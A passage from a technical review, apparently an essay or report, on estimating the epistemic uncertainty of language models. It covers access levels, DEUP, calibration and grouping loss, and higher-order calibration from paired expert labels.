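P(EU ≤ −ln γ, given H(p) ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L / [−ln(1 − γ) × P(H(p) ≤ δ)]

With an entropy threshold of 0.325, γ is 0.9, so a model that is confident and wrong assigns the correct answer a probability of at most 0.1 and incurs a loss of at least 2.30. If its average loss is 0.3, it can make such errors on at most 13% of questions (0.3 / 2.30). Suppose that 80% of its predictions have low entropy. Then at most 16% of those can be confident errors, and the other 84% or more have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.11 or less. With an average loss of 2, the lower bound on that share falls below zero. The bound is also useless if the model is rarely confident, because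 its average loss can then be small even if many of its few confident predictions are wrong.

A user needs correct answers to calculate L, and a figure from a public test applies only if the user's own questions are equally hard for the model. Low entropy is therefore more reassuring the more the user knows about the model's performance on similar questions. Even then, the bound applies to a group of questions, not to any single question.

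If a user knows that two answers are equally probable, low entropy becomes a sign of high epistemic uncertainty. A prediction of 0.5/0.5 then has an epistemic uncertainty of zero, while the more confident prediction of 0.9/0.1 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.51. Tomov and colleagues use a similar case to show that the problem comes from not knowing how ambiguous a question is, and that it would be manageable if the question were known to be at either extreme of ambiguity.

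*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that combining uncertainty scores with information on whether each question was ambiguous improved error prediction for every model, dataset and score in the study. On TriviaQA, the best combination ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 90% of the time. The method needs examples that people have already labelled as ambiguous or not, so the improvement comes from these outside labels and not from p.

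### What each missing kind of access blocks

Papers use different names for the same level of access to a model. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) includes token probabilities in black-box access. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call that grey-box access and reserve "black-box" for access to the output text alone, which is more restricted and more common.

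| What the user has | What this allows | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | Estimating p by counting answers; rewording questions and asking follow-ups | Exact probabilities, activations, other versions of the model |
| Written answers and token probabilities | Reading the probability of a particular wording without repeated sampling | Activations, other versions of the model |
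| Parameters | Reading activations; fine-tuning or perturbing many copies; keeping one version unchanged | Telling seen questions from unseen ones; measuring how much data the model had on a topic |
| Parameters and training data | Searching for a question or fact in the data; retraining on different data, if the user can afford it | p* itself, unless the data represent the truth fairly |

#### Parameters and training data

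A black-box user cannot draw from a posterior distribution, even roughly, because that requires producing several versions of the model that fit the data about equally well, for example by fine-tuning it several times.

The training data show where the model had little evidence to learn from. Without them, a user can't check whether a question appeared in training, estimate how densely the data cover the question's subject, or retrain the model with some of the data left out. The first check matters because a correct answer to a memorised question is weak evidence of how well the model will answer new questions of the same kind.

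The developers of the Olmo 3 models released both parameters and training data, so researchers can search the data directly. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, searched four of the Olmo training sets for runs of 13 tokens that also occur in their 15 test sets. The overlap was at most 2% for nine of the test sets and between 7% and 30% for the other six. Tomov and colleagues had no such data for the models they studied, so they relied on Wikipedia counts. Two other large text collections gave similar answer distributions, which suggests that public text can partly replace a private training set for well-documented facts. It can't do so for subjects it hardly mentions.

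#### Token probabilities and sampling settings

Providers can also withhold information about the output itself. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested the endpoints (each one model served by one provider) on OpenRouter, which gives access to models from more than 60 providers. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned token probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens at each position. The probabilities also fluctuated when the researchers repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the same one-letter prompt over two weeks.

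Even complete token probabilities would not replace repeated sampling for models that reason before they answer. The probability of the final answer depends on the chain of reasoning before it, while p is an average over all the chains the model might have written. Nakkiran and colleagues note that on hard problems such a model usually cannot predict its final answer before it finishes reasoning.

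Some providers also fix sampling settings. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer's error message shows that the API rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only the default of 1. This restriction matters little for estimating p, because a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but it rules out methods that rely on temperatures near zero. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the settings users can change differ between models, particularly among newer reasoning models.

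#### Changes without notice

Repeated samples estimate p only if they all come from the same model. In their study of token probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They detected about 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. These changes are not necessarily new models, since new software or hardware can also shift the outputs.

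A later method by Chauvin and colleagues works without token probabilities. It looks for prompts on which a model's two most probable first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, the model responds to such a prompt sometimes with one token and sometimes with the other, but a tiny change to its parameters is enough to make it produce the same one every time. The method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. However, the method needs a temperature at or near zero, and detecting a change does not show whether the model now knows more or less.

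A change to the model also makes any correction that a user has worked out for the older version unreliable. For example, if a user has measured on questions with known answers how often the model is wrong at a given level of agreement, those error rates may not hold after the provider replaces the model without notice.

#### Training that narrows the answers

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers and on judgments of which answers are better. This can change the spread of the model's answers for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives why this happens in two common methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Both reward the model for preferred answers and penalise it for moving away from its starting point.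 With typical settings, the best solution raises people's preferences to the 10th or even the 100th power. If 60% of people prefer an answer that names metformin to one that names a sulfonylurea, and the starting model gives both equal probability, the 10th power turns this 60/40 split into 98/2.

Karouzos and colleagues measured the effect in 13 versions of Olmo 3, drawing 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The average number of effectively different answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished assistants. The assistants kept 34% to 38% of the base model's diversity of meaning, while versions that had only reinforcement learning kept 93%. Suppressing the written reasoning did not restore the variety, so a user cannot recover it by asking for a direct answer.

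Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, and losing those is an improvement. To exclude them, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct outputs alone. About 83% of the drop remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming problems. The same narrowing can therefore come mostly from a loss of valid alternatives on one task and mostly from fewer errors on another, and a black-box user who sees only the narrower spread can't tell which happened.

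Post-training also weakens the link between confidence and accuracy that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models. Across more than 650 evaluations, many of the post-trained models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned only on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version with additional DPO training was clearly miscalibrated. Most commercial models have gone through post-training, so the public usually cannot query the version whose answer frequencies are most informative.

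### Methods that use the parameters

Three methods show what access to a model's internals adds. In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2024) create several plausible models with modest computation. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original parameter matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, giving W + BA, so training adjusts only B and A. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 65,536 if their shared dimension is 8. Balabanov and Linander fine-tune several such additions to Mistral-7b on the same multiple-choice questions, treat the resulting models as draws from a posterior distribution, and use their mutual information as the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

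This ensemble can only reveal uncertainty that fine-tuning leaves unresolved, because all its members share the same original parameters and any errors in them. The paper on this ensemble also distinguishes aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in an unusual way. It predicts that a current model will show high aleatoric uncertainty about the square root of 123456789, because the limitation may lie in the architecture and further training might not remove it. Measured against p*, that uncertainty is entirely epistemic, since the question has one answer.

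Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, replace copies of a large model with small "draft" models. Developers already use draft models to speed up text generation: the small model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them. Park and colleagues train several drafts on separate portions of data and add two quantities:

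estimate = disagreement among the drafts + KL(average of the drafts ‖ large model's average prediction)

The second term corrects for how poorly the drafts imitate the large model. To avoid running the large model many times, the method trains another small model to imitate the average prediction of many slightly altered copies of the large model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method reduced the estimation error by up to 37% compared with other approaches.

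However, the target of that estimate was the disagreement among copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to which Park and colleagues had added random noise. The result therefore shows that small models can reproduce this disagreement with little compute, but not that the disagreement matches the distance from the truth, since noisy copies can repeat the original's errors.

Bakman and colleagues come closer to measuring excess risk, using the model under an ideal prompt as a stand-in for p*. Their upper bound on a token's epistemic uncertainty is 2‖W‖ ‖h* − h‖, where h and h* are the final internal activations under the actual and ideal prompts, and W is the matrix that turns activations into token scores. Since h* is unknown, they assume that three features account for most of the gap when a model answers from a supplied document: its reliance on the document, its comprehension of the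 document and its honesty. They use a small set of labelled examples to locate each feature inside the model, then score an answer with three vector multiplications. The method detected wrong answers better than earlier methods did, but it also relies on labels and on an assumption about what the ideal model would do.

Access to parameters reduces the computation needed for some estimates and makes others possible, but none of these methods recovers p* from the model. In practice, developers have much more access than black-box users, but both have to get their information about the truth from outside the model.

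### Resources and assumptions that make estimation possible

A black-box user has several ways to obtain that information. With reference answers to a set of questions, the user can measure the model's errors and predict their size on similar new questions. Several independent correct answers to the same question show how much correct answers vary, and *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) uses pairs of them in training. Such answers are costly to collect, and Dai and colleagues caution that the resulting distribution can depend on the annotators' instructions.

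One approach needs no outside data but relies on the strong assumption that the model's predictions about a long series of future observations are coherent, meaning that they fit together like the forecasts of a single consistent statistician. The user can then have the model simulate the missing observations and see how much the conclusions vary between simulations. Alternatively, the user can compare the model with other language models, if their errors differ.

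The user can also clarify the question until only one reading is left and attribute the remaining spread in the answers to the model's ignorance. This assumes that the clarifications cover every valid reading and leave no real variation in the answer. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) points out that a question's actual ambiguity need not match the ambiguity that a particular model shows, since two models may each produce a different subset of the valid answers. A list of clarifications drawn from the model's own answers can therefore miss valid readings.

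## Estimating excess risk from questions with known answers

Lahlou and colleagues' Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP) estimates a model's excess risk from its errors on questions with known answers. Excess risk is the loss that a perfectly informed predictor would avoid.

### The DEUP procedure

DEUP needs a trained model f, a loss function and labelled examples that f did not learn from. It has three steps:

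1. Run f on each held-out example and record its loss against the known answer.
2. Train another model, the error predictor e, to predict that loss from the input.
3. For a new input x, subtract an estimate a(x) of the aleatoric uncertainty from the predicted loss, so that u(x) = e(x) − a(x).

A single recorded loss is a noisy measurement because it depends on which outcome occurred. Lahlou and colleagues train e with squared error, which is lowest when e predicts the average, so with enough data e(x) approaches the expected loss at x. In the hospital example, where the model predicts a stay of eight days, a patient who stays eight days gives a loss of 0, and one who stays four days gives 16. Over many similar patients the losses average 13, and subtracting the variance of 4 leaves an excess risk of 9.

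None of these steps requires access to the internals of f. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (2021) introduces the Risk Advisor, a framework that also predicts the failures of black-box classifiers with a separate model. But it fits that model to the classifier's training data, which users of commercial language models do not have.

### Finding the aleatoric part

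The subtraction in the last step is easy when the outcome has no noise. For trivia questions with one correct answer, a(x) is zero, so the predicted loss is already an estimate of the excess risk.

Under squared loss, the aleatoric part is the variance of the outcomes for a given input, so a user who can observe several outcomes for the same input can estimate it. The average squared deviation of K outcomes from their own mean underestimates this variance on average, so Lahlou and colleagues multiply it by K/(K − 1) and train a predictor on the corrected values. For example, if two patients with identical records stay in hospital for three and seven days, the average squared deviation is 4 and the corrected variance is 8. One pair gives a crude estimate, but the errors average out over many pairs.

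Often neither option is available. In that case, Lahlou and colleagues set a(x) to zero and use the whole expected loss as a cautious substitute for the excess risk. The aleatoric part cannot be negative under the losses used here, so the expected loss is an upper bound on the excess risk and exceeds it by the aleatoric uncertainty. For the model that answered the *Frozen* question with 0.9 for Elsa and 0.1 for Anna, the bound is 0.83 and the excess risk is 0.20. The bound fails if the error predictor underestimates the loss.

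Lahlou and colleagues consider this substitute suitable for ranking inputs if aleatoric uncertainty varies little between them. Questions put to a language model do not meet that condition. If a model gives probability 0.6 to the only correct answer to a question, its expected log loss is 0.51, all of it epistemic. If another question has two equally probable answers and the model correctly gives each 0.5, the expected loss is 0.69, none of it epistemic. The upper bound therefore ranks the second question higher in epistemic uncertainty, although it has none.

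The entropy of the model's own predictions is easy to estimate from samples, but it is an unreliable substitute for the missing noise term because it can differ from the actual noise in the answers. If a question has one right answer and the model splits its answers evenly between that and a wrong one, its expected loss and its entropy are both 0.69. Subtracting the entropy from the loss gives an estimated excess risk of zero, although the entire loss is excess risk.

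### A test on unfamiliar images

Lahlou and colleagues tested DEUP on classifiers trained on the ten classes of CIFAR10 photographs. To train the error predictor on unfamiliar images without extra data, they trained five auxiliary classifiers on eight classes each and recorded each classifier's losses on the two classes left out of its training.

They then ran the main classifier on pictures of house numbers. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual loss was 0.426 for DEUP and 0.381 for a deep ensemble of five networks. With a larger classifier, the correlations were 0.465 and 0.401. On the simpler task of telling house numbers from familiar photographs, DEUP and the ensemble both scored 93.3%.

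This is a modest advantage on small image classifiers, and the experiment did not test how well epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty were separated. Lahlou and colleagues ignored the aleatoric part because measuring it would have required studying how people label the images.

The choice of features mattered considerably. The error predictor that scored 0.426 received two numbers instead of the image: an estimate of how densely the training data covered similar images, and the variance of another model's predictions. An error predictor that received only the image scored 0.366, below the ensemble. Black-box users are closer to the second situation because they have the question but not the training data.

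### Adapting the procedure to a language model

The loss function has to suit what the language model returns.

| What the user has | Possible loss on a question with a known answer | What the loss leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One written answer | 0 if it is right, 1 if it is wrong | The model's confidence |
| An answer with a stated confidence s | (s − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong | The probabilities of other answers |
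| Many answers grouped into semantic classes | Log loss or Brier score | Differences within a class |

With a single written answer per question, the error predictor estimates the probability that the answer is wrong. Repeated sampling reveals more about the model's distribution over answers. Under log loss, however, a few questions whose correct answer never appears in the samples can dominate the error predictor's training, even if the user gives missing answers a small probability to keep the loss finite. The Brier score avoids this problem because it never exceeds 2.

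When questions have several valid answers, evaluators also have to decide how to grade them. If the grader accepts any reasonable drug for type 2 diabetes, a model that always names metformin has zero loss. The error predictor then predicts the risk of an invalid answer, which may be all the user needs, but not whether the model has learned the alternatives.

An error predictor can work from the text of the question and answer alone. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, APRICOT, which groups similar questions and trains the predictor on the language model's accuracy within each group. A group's accuracy is less noisy than a single right or wrong answer, but using it assumes that the questions in a group are about equally hard for the model.

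A user can add the language model's stated confidence and the semantic entropy of its repeated answers as features. The density feature from the image experiment has no real equivalent here. A new question's closeness to the labelled ones shows where the error predictor lacks evidence, not where the language model does.

The number of labeled questions needed depends largely on how often the model gets them wrong. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study of environmental predictions, found too few errors in 488 days of data to fit an error predictor reliably. Its final training set had 1,195 rows with an error rate of 8.2%, or about 98 errors. If a language model is wrong on 2% of a user's questions, collecting 98 errors takes about 4,900 labels. The case study enlarged its training set by refitting the main model on earlier years and testing it on later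 ones, but a black-box user cannot refit the model.

Separate estimates for each topic need more labels than a single overall estimate. If the model is right about 70% of the time, measuring its accuracy on one topic with a standard error of five percentage points takes 84 questions. Twenty topics take 1,680, and splitting each topic by confidence level would take more.

### Contaminated questions and new topics

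A black-box user cannot check whether a model has memorised some of the "held-out" questions. If it has, its losses on the set will be too low, and Lahlou and colleagues warn that an error predictor trained on such losses generally underestimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model answers 60% of fresh questions correctly but has memorised 30% of a test set and gets all of those right. Its accuracy on the set is 72%, so the error predictor learns an average error rate of 28% instead of 40%.

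Privately written questions are the safest way to avoid testing a model on items it has memorised. Questions about events after the model's training are certainly new to it, but it had no chance to learn the answers, so its errors on them overstate its ignorance of older subjects. New questions about long-established facts avoid both problems. For an existing test set, a user can reword the questions and compare the model's accuracy on the two versions. A model that has learned what insulin does should still answer correctly when the wording changes, so a large drop in accuracy suggests that it had memorised the test items.

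The error predictor can also be unreliable on topics missing from its training data. If all the labelled questions concern medicine and history, its estimate for tax law is a guess. A user can measure this weakness by removing one topic at a time, training the error predictor on the others and comparing predicted with actual losses on the removed topic. This test is weaker than the one Lahlou and colleagues ran on images, because they retrained the main classifier without the removed classes and could observe how it behaved on classes it had never seen, while a black-box user cannot remove a topic from the language model's training data.

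### Can training teach a model its own ignorance?

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, object to a related way of learning epistemic uncertainty. They study second-order predictors, which output a distribution over possible probabilities instead of a single probability. A wide distribution is supposed to indicate high epistemic uncertainty. Developers commonly train these predictors by averaging the ordinary loss over the output distribution.

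Squared loss shows why this fails. Let θ be a probability drawn from the predictor's distribution and θ̄ its mean. For an outcome y, which is 0 or 1, the average loss is

average of (y − θ)² = (y − θ̄)² + variance of θ

Any spread adds to the loss, so training removes it. For a coin, a predictor minimizes its loss by putting all its weight on one probability of heads, which is 0.6 after six heads in ten tosses and 1 after a single toss that lands heads. Bengs and colleagues prove that the same happens under log loss and other convex losses, however little data there is.

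Some methods therefore add a penalty for certainty. In simulations, Bengs and colleagues measured the remaining uncertainty about a fair coin on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (complete ignorance). It was 0 after ten tosses with a very weak penalty, and still 4.87 after 100,000 tosses with a strong one. They prove that penalties below one limit or above another fail, but acknowledge that their proofs may not cover some values in between. The difficulty arises because training data contain outcomes but no examples of the correct degree of uncertainty.

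Lahlou and colleagues reply that their error predictor takes account of the training set as well as the input. Features such as data density change as the main model learns, so the estimated uncertainty can fall when it should. This suits a model that keeps acquiring data, but a user querying one fixed version of a language model has no changing training set to represent.

DEUP is simpler to defend in that case, because the expected loss of a fixed model on a given question has a definite value, and held-out losses are noisy measurements of it. Bengs and colleagues themselves describe DEUP as an alternative to the second-order predictors in their theorems. But part of their objection still applies to the aleatoric estimate. They point out that one cannot learn a probability from one outcome per input without assuming that similar inputs have similar outcome probabilities, and a(x) depends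 on that assumption when there are no repeated outcomes.

### Calibration error and grouping loss

Labelled questions can reveal part of the excess risk without any estimate of the aleatoric part. Suppose that a model states the same confidence s for many answers. Let q be the true probability that a particular answer is correct, and q̄ the average of q over all the answers with that confidence. Under squared loss, the average excess risk splits as follows:

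average of (s − q)² = (s − q̄)² + variance of q

excess risk = calibration error + grouping loss

Calibration error comes from stating the wrong confidence on average, and grouping loss from giving the same confidence to answers whose true probabilities differ. *Uncertainty in the LLM era* (Varoquaux, 2025) credits Kull and Flach with the general version of this split, which also covers log loss.

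Suppose that a model states a confidence of 0.8 for its answers to 100 medical questions:

| | Pharmacology | Anatomy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Accuracy | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The calibration error is (0.8 − 0.7)², or 0.01. If we take the measured accuracies as exact, each subject's accuracy is 0.1 from the average, which adds a grouping loss of 0.01. Lowering the stated confidence to 0.7 would remove the calibration error but leave the grouping loss, because the model would still give both subjects the same confidence.

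The true grouping loss may be higher, since the probabilities can also vary within each subject. *Beyond calibration* (2022), which illustrates grouping loss with a similar pair of 0.6 and 0.8, proves that dividing the questions into groups always gives a lower bound. The total squared loss in the table is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64, or 0.22, and two different accounts of it fit the same labels:

- If every answer within a subject has the same chance of being correct, the excess risk is 0.02 and the other 0.20 is aleatoric.
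- If every question has one right answer and the model always gives the same reply, each q is either 0 or 1. The aleatoric part is then zero, the grouping loss is 0.21 and the excess risk is 0.22.

The excess risk is therefore between 0.02, the part detectable from the subjects, and 0.22, DEUP's upper bound when the aleatoric part is unknown. Better features can raise the lower bound, and evidence about the noise can reduce the upper bound.

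Language models show differences of this kind. Varoquaux's slides plot Mistral 7B's stated confidence against its accuracy on people's birth dates, with separate curves for different nationalities. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) found significant variations in confidence between groups. Recalibrating each group separately reduced biases against minorities.

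An ordinary calibration check can miss such errors entirely. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) describes the extreme case, where subgroups err in opposite directions and the errors cancel at every confidence level. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) tested audits on simulated errors in prediction models. When local errors offset each other, an overall comparison flagged a problem in at most 0.7% of runs. An audit that searched for affected groups found many of them, with F1 scores of 0.45 to 0.62. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases found, and its maximum is 1.

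An audit's performance also depends on how it forms its groups. In those simulations, the same audit did worse when the errors followed a feature unrelated to the outcome. Groups fitted to the model's own errors did better in that setting, in one case with an F1 score of 0.75 against 0.43.

### Estimating grouping loss from a black box

Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, developed estimators that also learn the groups from a model's errors. They need a confidence score for each input and a label showing whether the event occurred, such as whether an answer was correct. The procedure has four steps:

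1. Fit a curve that converts the model's stated confidence into the frequency actually observed at that confidence.
2. Subtract the recalibrated confidence from each label to get a residual. A correct answer at 0.7 has a residual of 0.3, and a wrong one has −0.7.
3. Fit a decision tree to the residuals. The tree splits the inputs by yes-or-no questions about their features until each final group, or leaf, contains inputs with similar residuals.
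4. Estimate the average residual in each leaf from examples that did not help to choose the splits.

Averaging the residuals makes an aleatoric estimate unnecessary. Randomness in the outcomes raises some residuals and lowers others, and in a large leaf these effects cancel, leaving the model's systematic error. DEUP averages losses, which are never negative, so the noise raises the average instead of cancelling.

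Squaring the average residual brings some of the noise back, because even a leaf with no systematic error will rarely average exactly zero. The estimator therefore subtracts the expected effect of chance:

grouping loss estimate = Σ (n_j/n) (r_j² − v_j/n_j)

Here n is the number of examples, n_j is the number in leaf j, and r_j and v_j are the mean and variance of the residuals in that leaf. In the medical example, the recalibrated confidence is 0.7 and the average residuals are −0.1 and 0.1, so both squares are 0.01. With 50 questions per subject, chance alone would contribute 0.004 on average, so the corrected estimate is about 0.006.

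*Beyond calibration* estimated the grouping loss separately at each confidence level, which left few labels for each estimate. The new tree can put all the answers on which the model is overconfident by 0.1 into one leaf, whether the stated confidence was 0.6 or 0.9. According to Papernotes' *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, an online summary of the paper, the actual grouping loss was 0.0041 on weather data with known true probabilities. The new estimates approached that value from below and needed fewer examples than the older method.

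Melo and colleagues prove that their estimator is asymptotically consistent, so it approaches the full grouping loss as the data grow. The proof requires the leaves to become finer while their number grows more slowly than the square root of the number of examples. Papernotes gives a minimum leaf size of 15 in the experiments. If that minimum stayed fixed, the number of leaves could grow in proportion to the data, which the proof does not allow. For a limited set of questions, it is safer to read the result as an estimate of the variation the tree detected.

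The tree can detect variation only if its features capture it. According to Papernotes, the method uses the original columns for tabular data and a network's internal representations for images and text. Someone with free-text questions and only black-box access to the model would have to get representations from another model, and those may not separate the questions that are easy for the original model from those that are hard for it.

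#### Results for language models

Melo and colleagues applied the estimators to questions with real aleatoric uncertainty. Papernotes lists 27 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and five tasks from the American Community Survey, a large survey of US households. In one task, a model reads a description of a person and estimates the probability that the person has a high income. People who fit the same description have different incomes, so even a perfect predictor would sometimes be wrong.

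The models had substantial grouping loss, which decreased with size and with instruction tuning (further training on examples of instructions and good responses). This is compatible with the finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that post-training often makes models overconfident, because a model that overstates its confidence by the same amount everywhere has a large calibration error but no grouping loss. A single correction curve would fix that model, whereas a model with different errors for different groups needs a separate correction for each group.

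The leaves also show where the errors occur. Papernotes mentions a model that underestimated the chance of a high income for a subgroup of women with graduate-level education. An average over all confidence levels would not show this mistake.

### Using the estimates to make decisions

An error in a probability matters to a user only if it changes a decision. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, calculate how much a decision based on imperfect probabilities costs compared with one based on the true probabilities. Suppose that a user gains 1 from using a correct answer, loses 3 from using a wrong one and gets 0 from discarding it. Using the answer is worthwhile if its probability of being correct is at least 0.75. When the model's confidence leads to the wrong choice, the excess cost is

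(1 + 3) × |q − 0.75|

and otherwise it is zero. If the accuracies in the medical example are the true probabilities, the costs per question are:

| Basis for the decision | Pharmacology | Anatomy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence of 0.8: use every answer | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Recalibrated confidence of 0.7: discard every answer | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Separate confidences of 0.6 and 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

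Recalibration removes 0.20 of the average loss, and correcting each subject separately removes the remaining 0.10. Perez-Lebel and colleagues report that such a split shows when further training is worth the expense. They also suggest that recalibrating many overlapping groups can be a cheaper alternative to fine-tuning.

Melo and colleagues estimate this excess cost for individual inputs. They add the average residual of an input's leaf to its recalibrated confidence and check whether the corrected value would change the decision. If it would, the estimated cost is the distance between the corrected value and the threshold. A small residual near the threshold can therefore affect the estimate more than a larger one far from it.

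They used the estimates to build a cascade, in which a cheap model handles each input first and a more expensive one takes over when the estimated excess risk is high. Varoquaux describes a sequence of Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. On the income task, Papernotes reports that the cascade was 4% more accurate than the largest model alone, at about 30% of its cost. The cascade was also up to 2% more accurate than both a version that considered only calibration error and a router trained to choose between models. These gains were measured on a survey task with fixed features and older open models, so they may not carry over to open-ended questions. The cascade also had labelled examples of the models' mistakes, which the largest model alone did not have.

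Varoquaux uses two questions to explain why a cascade should not pass on every uncertain answer. If a language model is uncertain about Einstein's birth date, it should pass the question to a larger model, which can probably answer it. Passing on a question about what shirt Varoquaux is wearing today would not help, because the larger model has no better information. However, the estimated excess risk compares the current model with a perfect predictor, not with the next model in the cascade. If the larger model lacks the same information as the current one, the user pays for another wrong answer.

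## Collecting several independent answers to the same question

With one known answer per question, a user can often find only upper and lower bounds on a model's excess risk, because the noise in the answers is unknown. A second, independent answer to each question lets the user estimate that noise. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, using X-ray scans as an example.

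Suppose that, for each scan in a large group, a model estimates a 50% probability that a doctor would recommend a cast. The uncertainty is aleatoric if every scan is ambiguous and doctors split evenly on each one. But half the scans might clearly need a cast and the other half clearly not, in which case the uncertainty is epistemic, because a better model would tell them apart.

If one doctor labels each scan, about half the labels will be "cast" in both groups, and the model will look perfectly calibrated in both. Two doctors who label each scan independently produce different patterns:

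| Labels from the two doctors | Ambiguous group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Both "cast" | 25% | 50% |
| Both "no cast" | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% |

Ahdritz and colleagues call k independent labels for the same input a k-snapshot, so a pair of opinions is a 2-snapshot. In this example, the true distribution p* is the distribution of doctors' opinions, which may not match what is best for the patient.

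### Calibration for more than one label

An ordinary predictor can only output 0.5 for both groups. A higher-order predictor outputs a mixture, which is a weighted list of possible values for the true probability. The right mixture puts all the weight on 0.5 for the ambiguous group, and half on 0 and half on 1 for the mixed group.

A predictor is higher-order calibrated if every mixture it outputs matches the true probabilities of the inputs that receive it. Nobody observes those probabilities, so Ahdritz and colleagues also define a condition that a user can check. Under kth-order calibration, the predicted frequencies of the possible k-snapshots match the actual frequencies among inputs with the same prediction. For k = 1 this is ordinary calibration. As k grows it approaches higher-order calibration, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. For yes-or-no questions, 100 labels per question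 are enough to bring the observed share of "yes" within 0.05 of the true probability on average.

The main guarantee of higher-order calibration concerns the mutual information decomposition, in which total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. If a predictor is higher-order calibrated, its aleatoric estimate equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over all inputs that receive the same prediction. Its epistemic estimate equals the average KL divergence from the true distributions of those inputs to their mean. The entropy of the average prediction also equals its expected log loss over those inputs, which is the other meaning of total uncertainty.

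The proof makes no assumption about how the data arise or whether the model class is adequate. The ensemble whose members all answered "glucagon" used the same decomposition, but its estimates were wrong because its members' answers did not match the truth. Higher-order calibration rules out this failure, but establishing that a model has it requires labels.

A predictor can estimate aleatoric uncertainty accurately and still misjudge its epistemic uncertainty. Suppose every question has one right answer and the predictor is always certain of a wrong one. It correctly estimates zero aleatoric uncertainty, but it also estimates zero epistemic uncertainty, even though all its answers are wrong.

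### Why two labels are enough

Let q be the true probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". The lowest squared loss that any predictor can expect on that question is the variance, q(1 − q), so this is its aleatoric uncertainty. (The Brier score, which sums the errors over both answers, gives twice this value. The "Brier entropy" that Ahdritz and colleagues use is four times as large, so that its maximum is 1.) Averaged over a group of questions, it is

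average of q(1 − q) = average of q − average of q²

The share of "yes" labels estimates the average of q. Two independent experts both answer "yes" with probability q², so the share of pairs with two "yes" labels estimates the average of q². Larger snapshots can make the estimate more precise, but pairs are enough. Half the disagreement rate also gives the aleatoric uncertainty directly, because two experts disagree with probability 2q(1 − q).

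Shannon entropy, the measure behind log loss, is harder to estimate because it is not a simple polynomial in q. A close approximation requires higher powers of q, and estimating the average of qⁿ takes n labels per question. In the theorem for Shannon entropy, the number of snapshots grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore recommend Brier entropy for most practical purposes. When both measures are scaled to a maximum of 1, they differ by at most 0.15.

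### Counting agreements for a black-box model

Ahdritz and colleagues give a procedure that works on a finished model and needs only its predictions. For yes-or-no questions and pairs of labels, it has three steps:

1. Group the questions by the probability that the model states for "yes".
2. Have two experts answer each question independently, without seeing each other's answer or the model's.
3. In each group, count the pairs that agree on "yes", agree on "no" or disagree.

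Suppose the model states a probability of 0.5 for each of 200 questions. Both experts answer "yes" to 90 of them and "no" to another 90, and they disagree on the remaining 20.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average of q | 200 "yes" labels out of 400 | 0.50 |
| Average of q² | 90 pairs out of 200 | 0.45 |
| Total uncertainty (expected squared loss) | 0.50 × (1 − 0.50) | 0.25 |
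| Aleatoric uncertainty | 0.50 − 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.45 − 0.50² | 0.20 |

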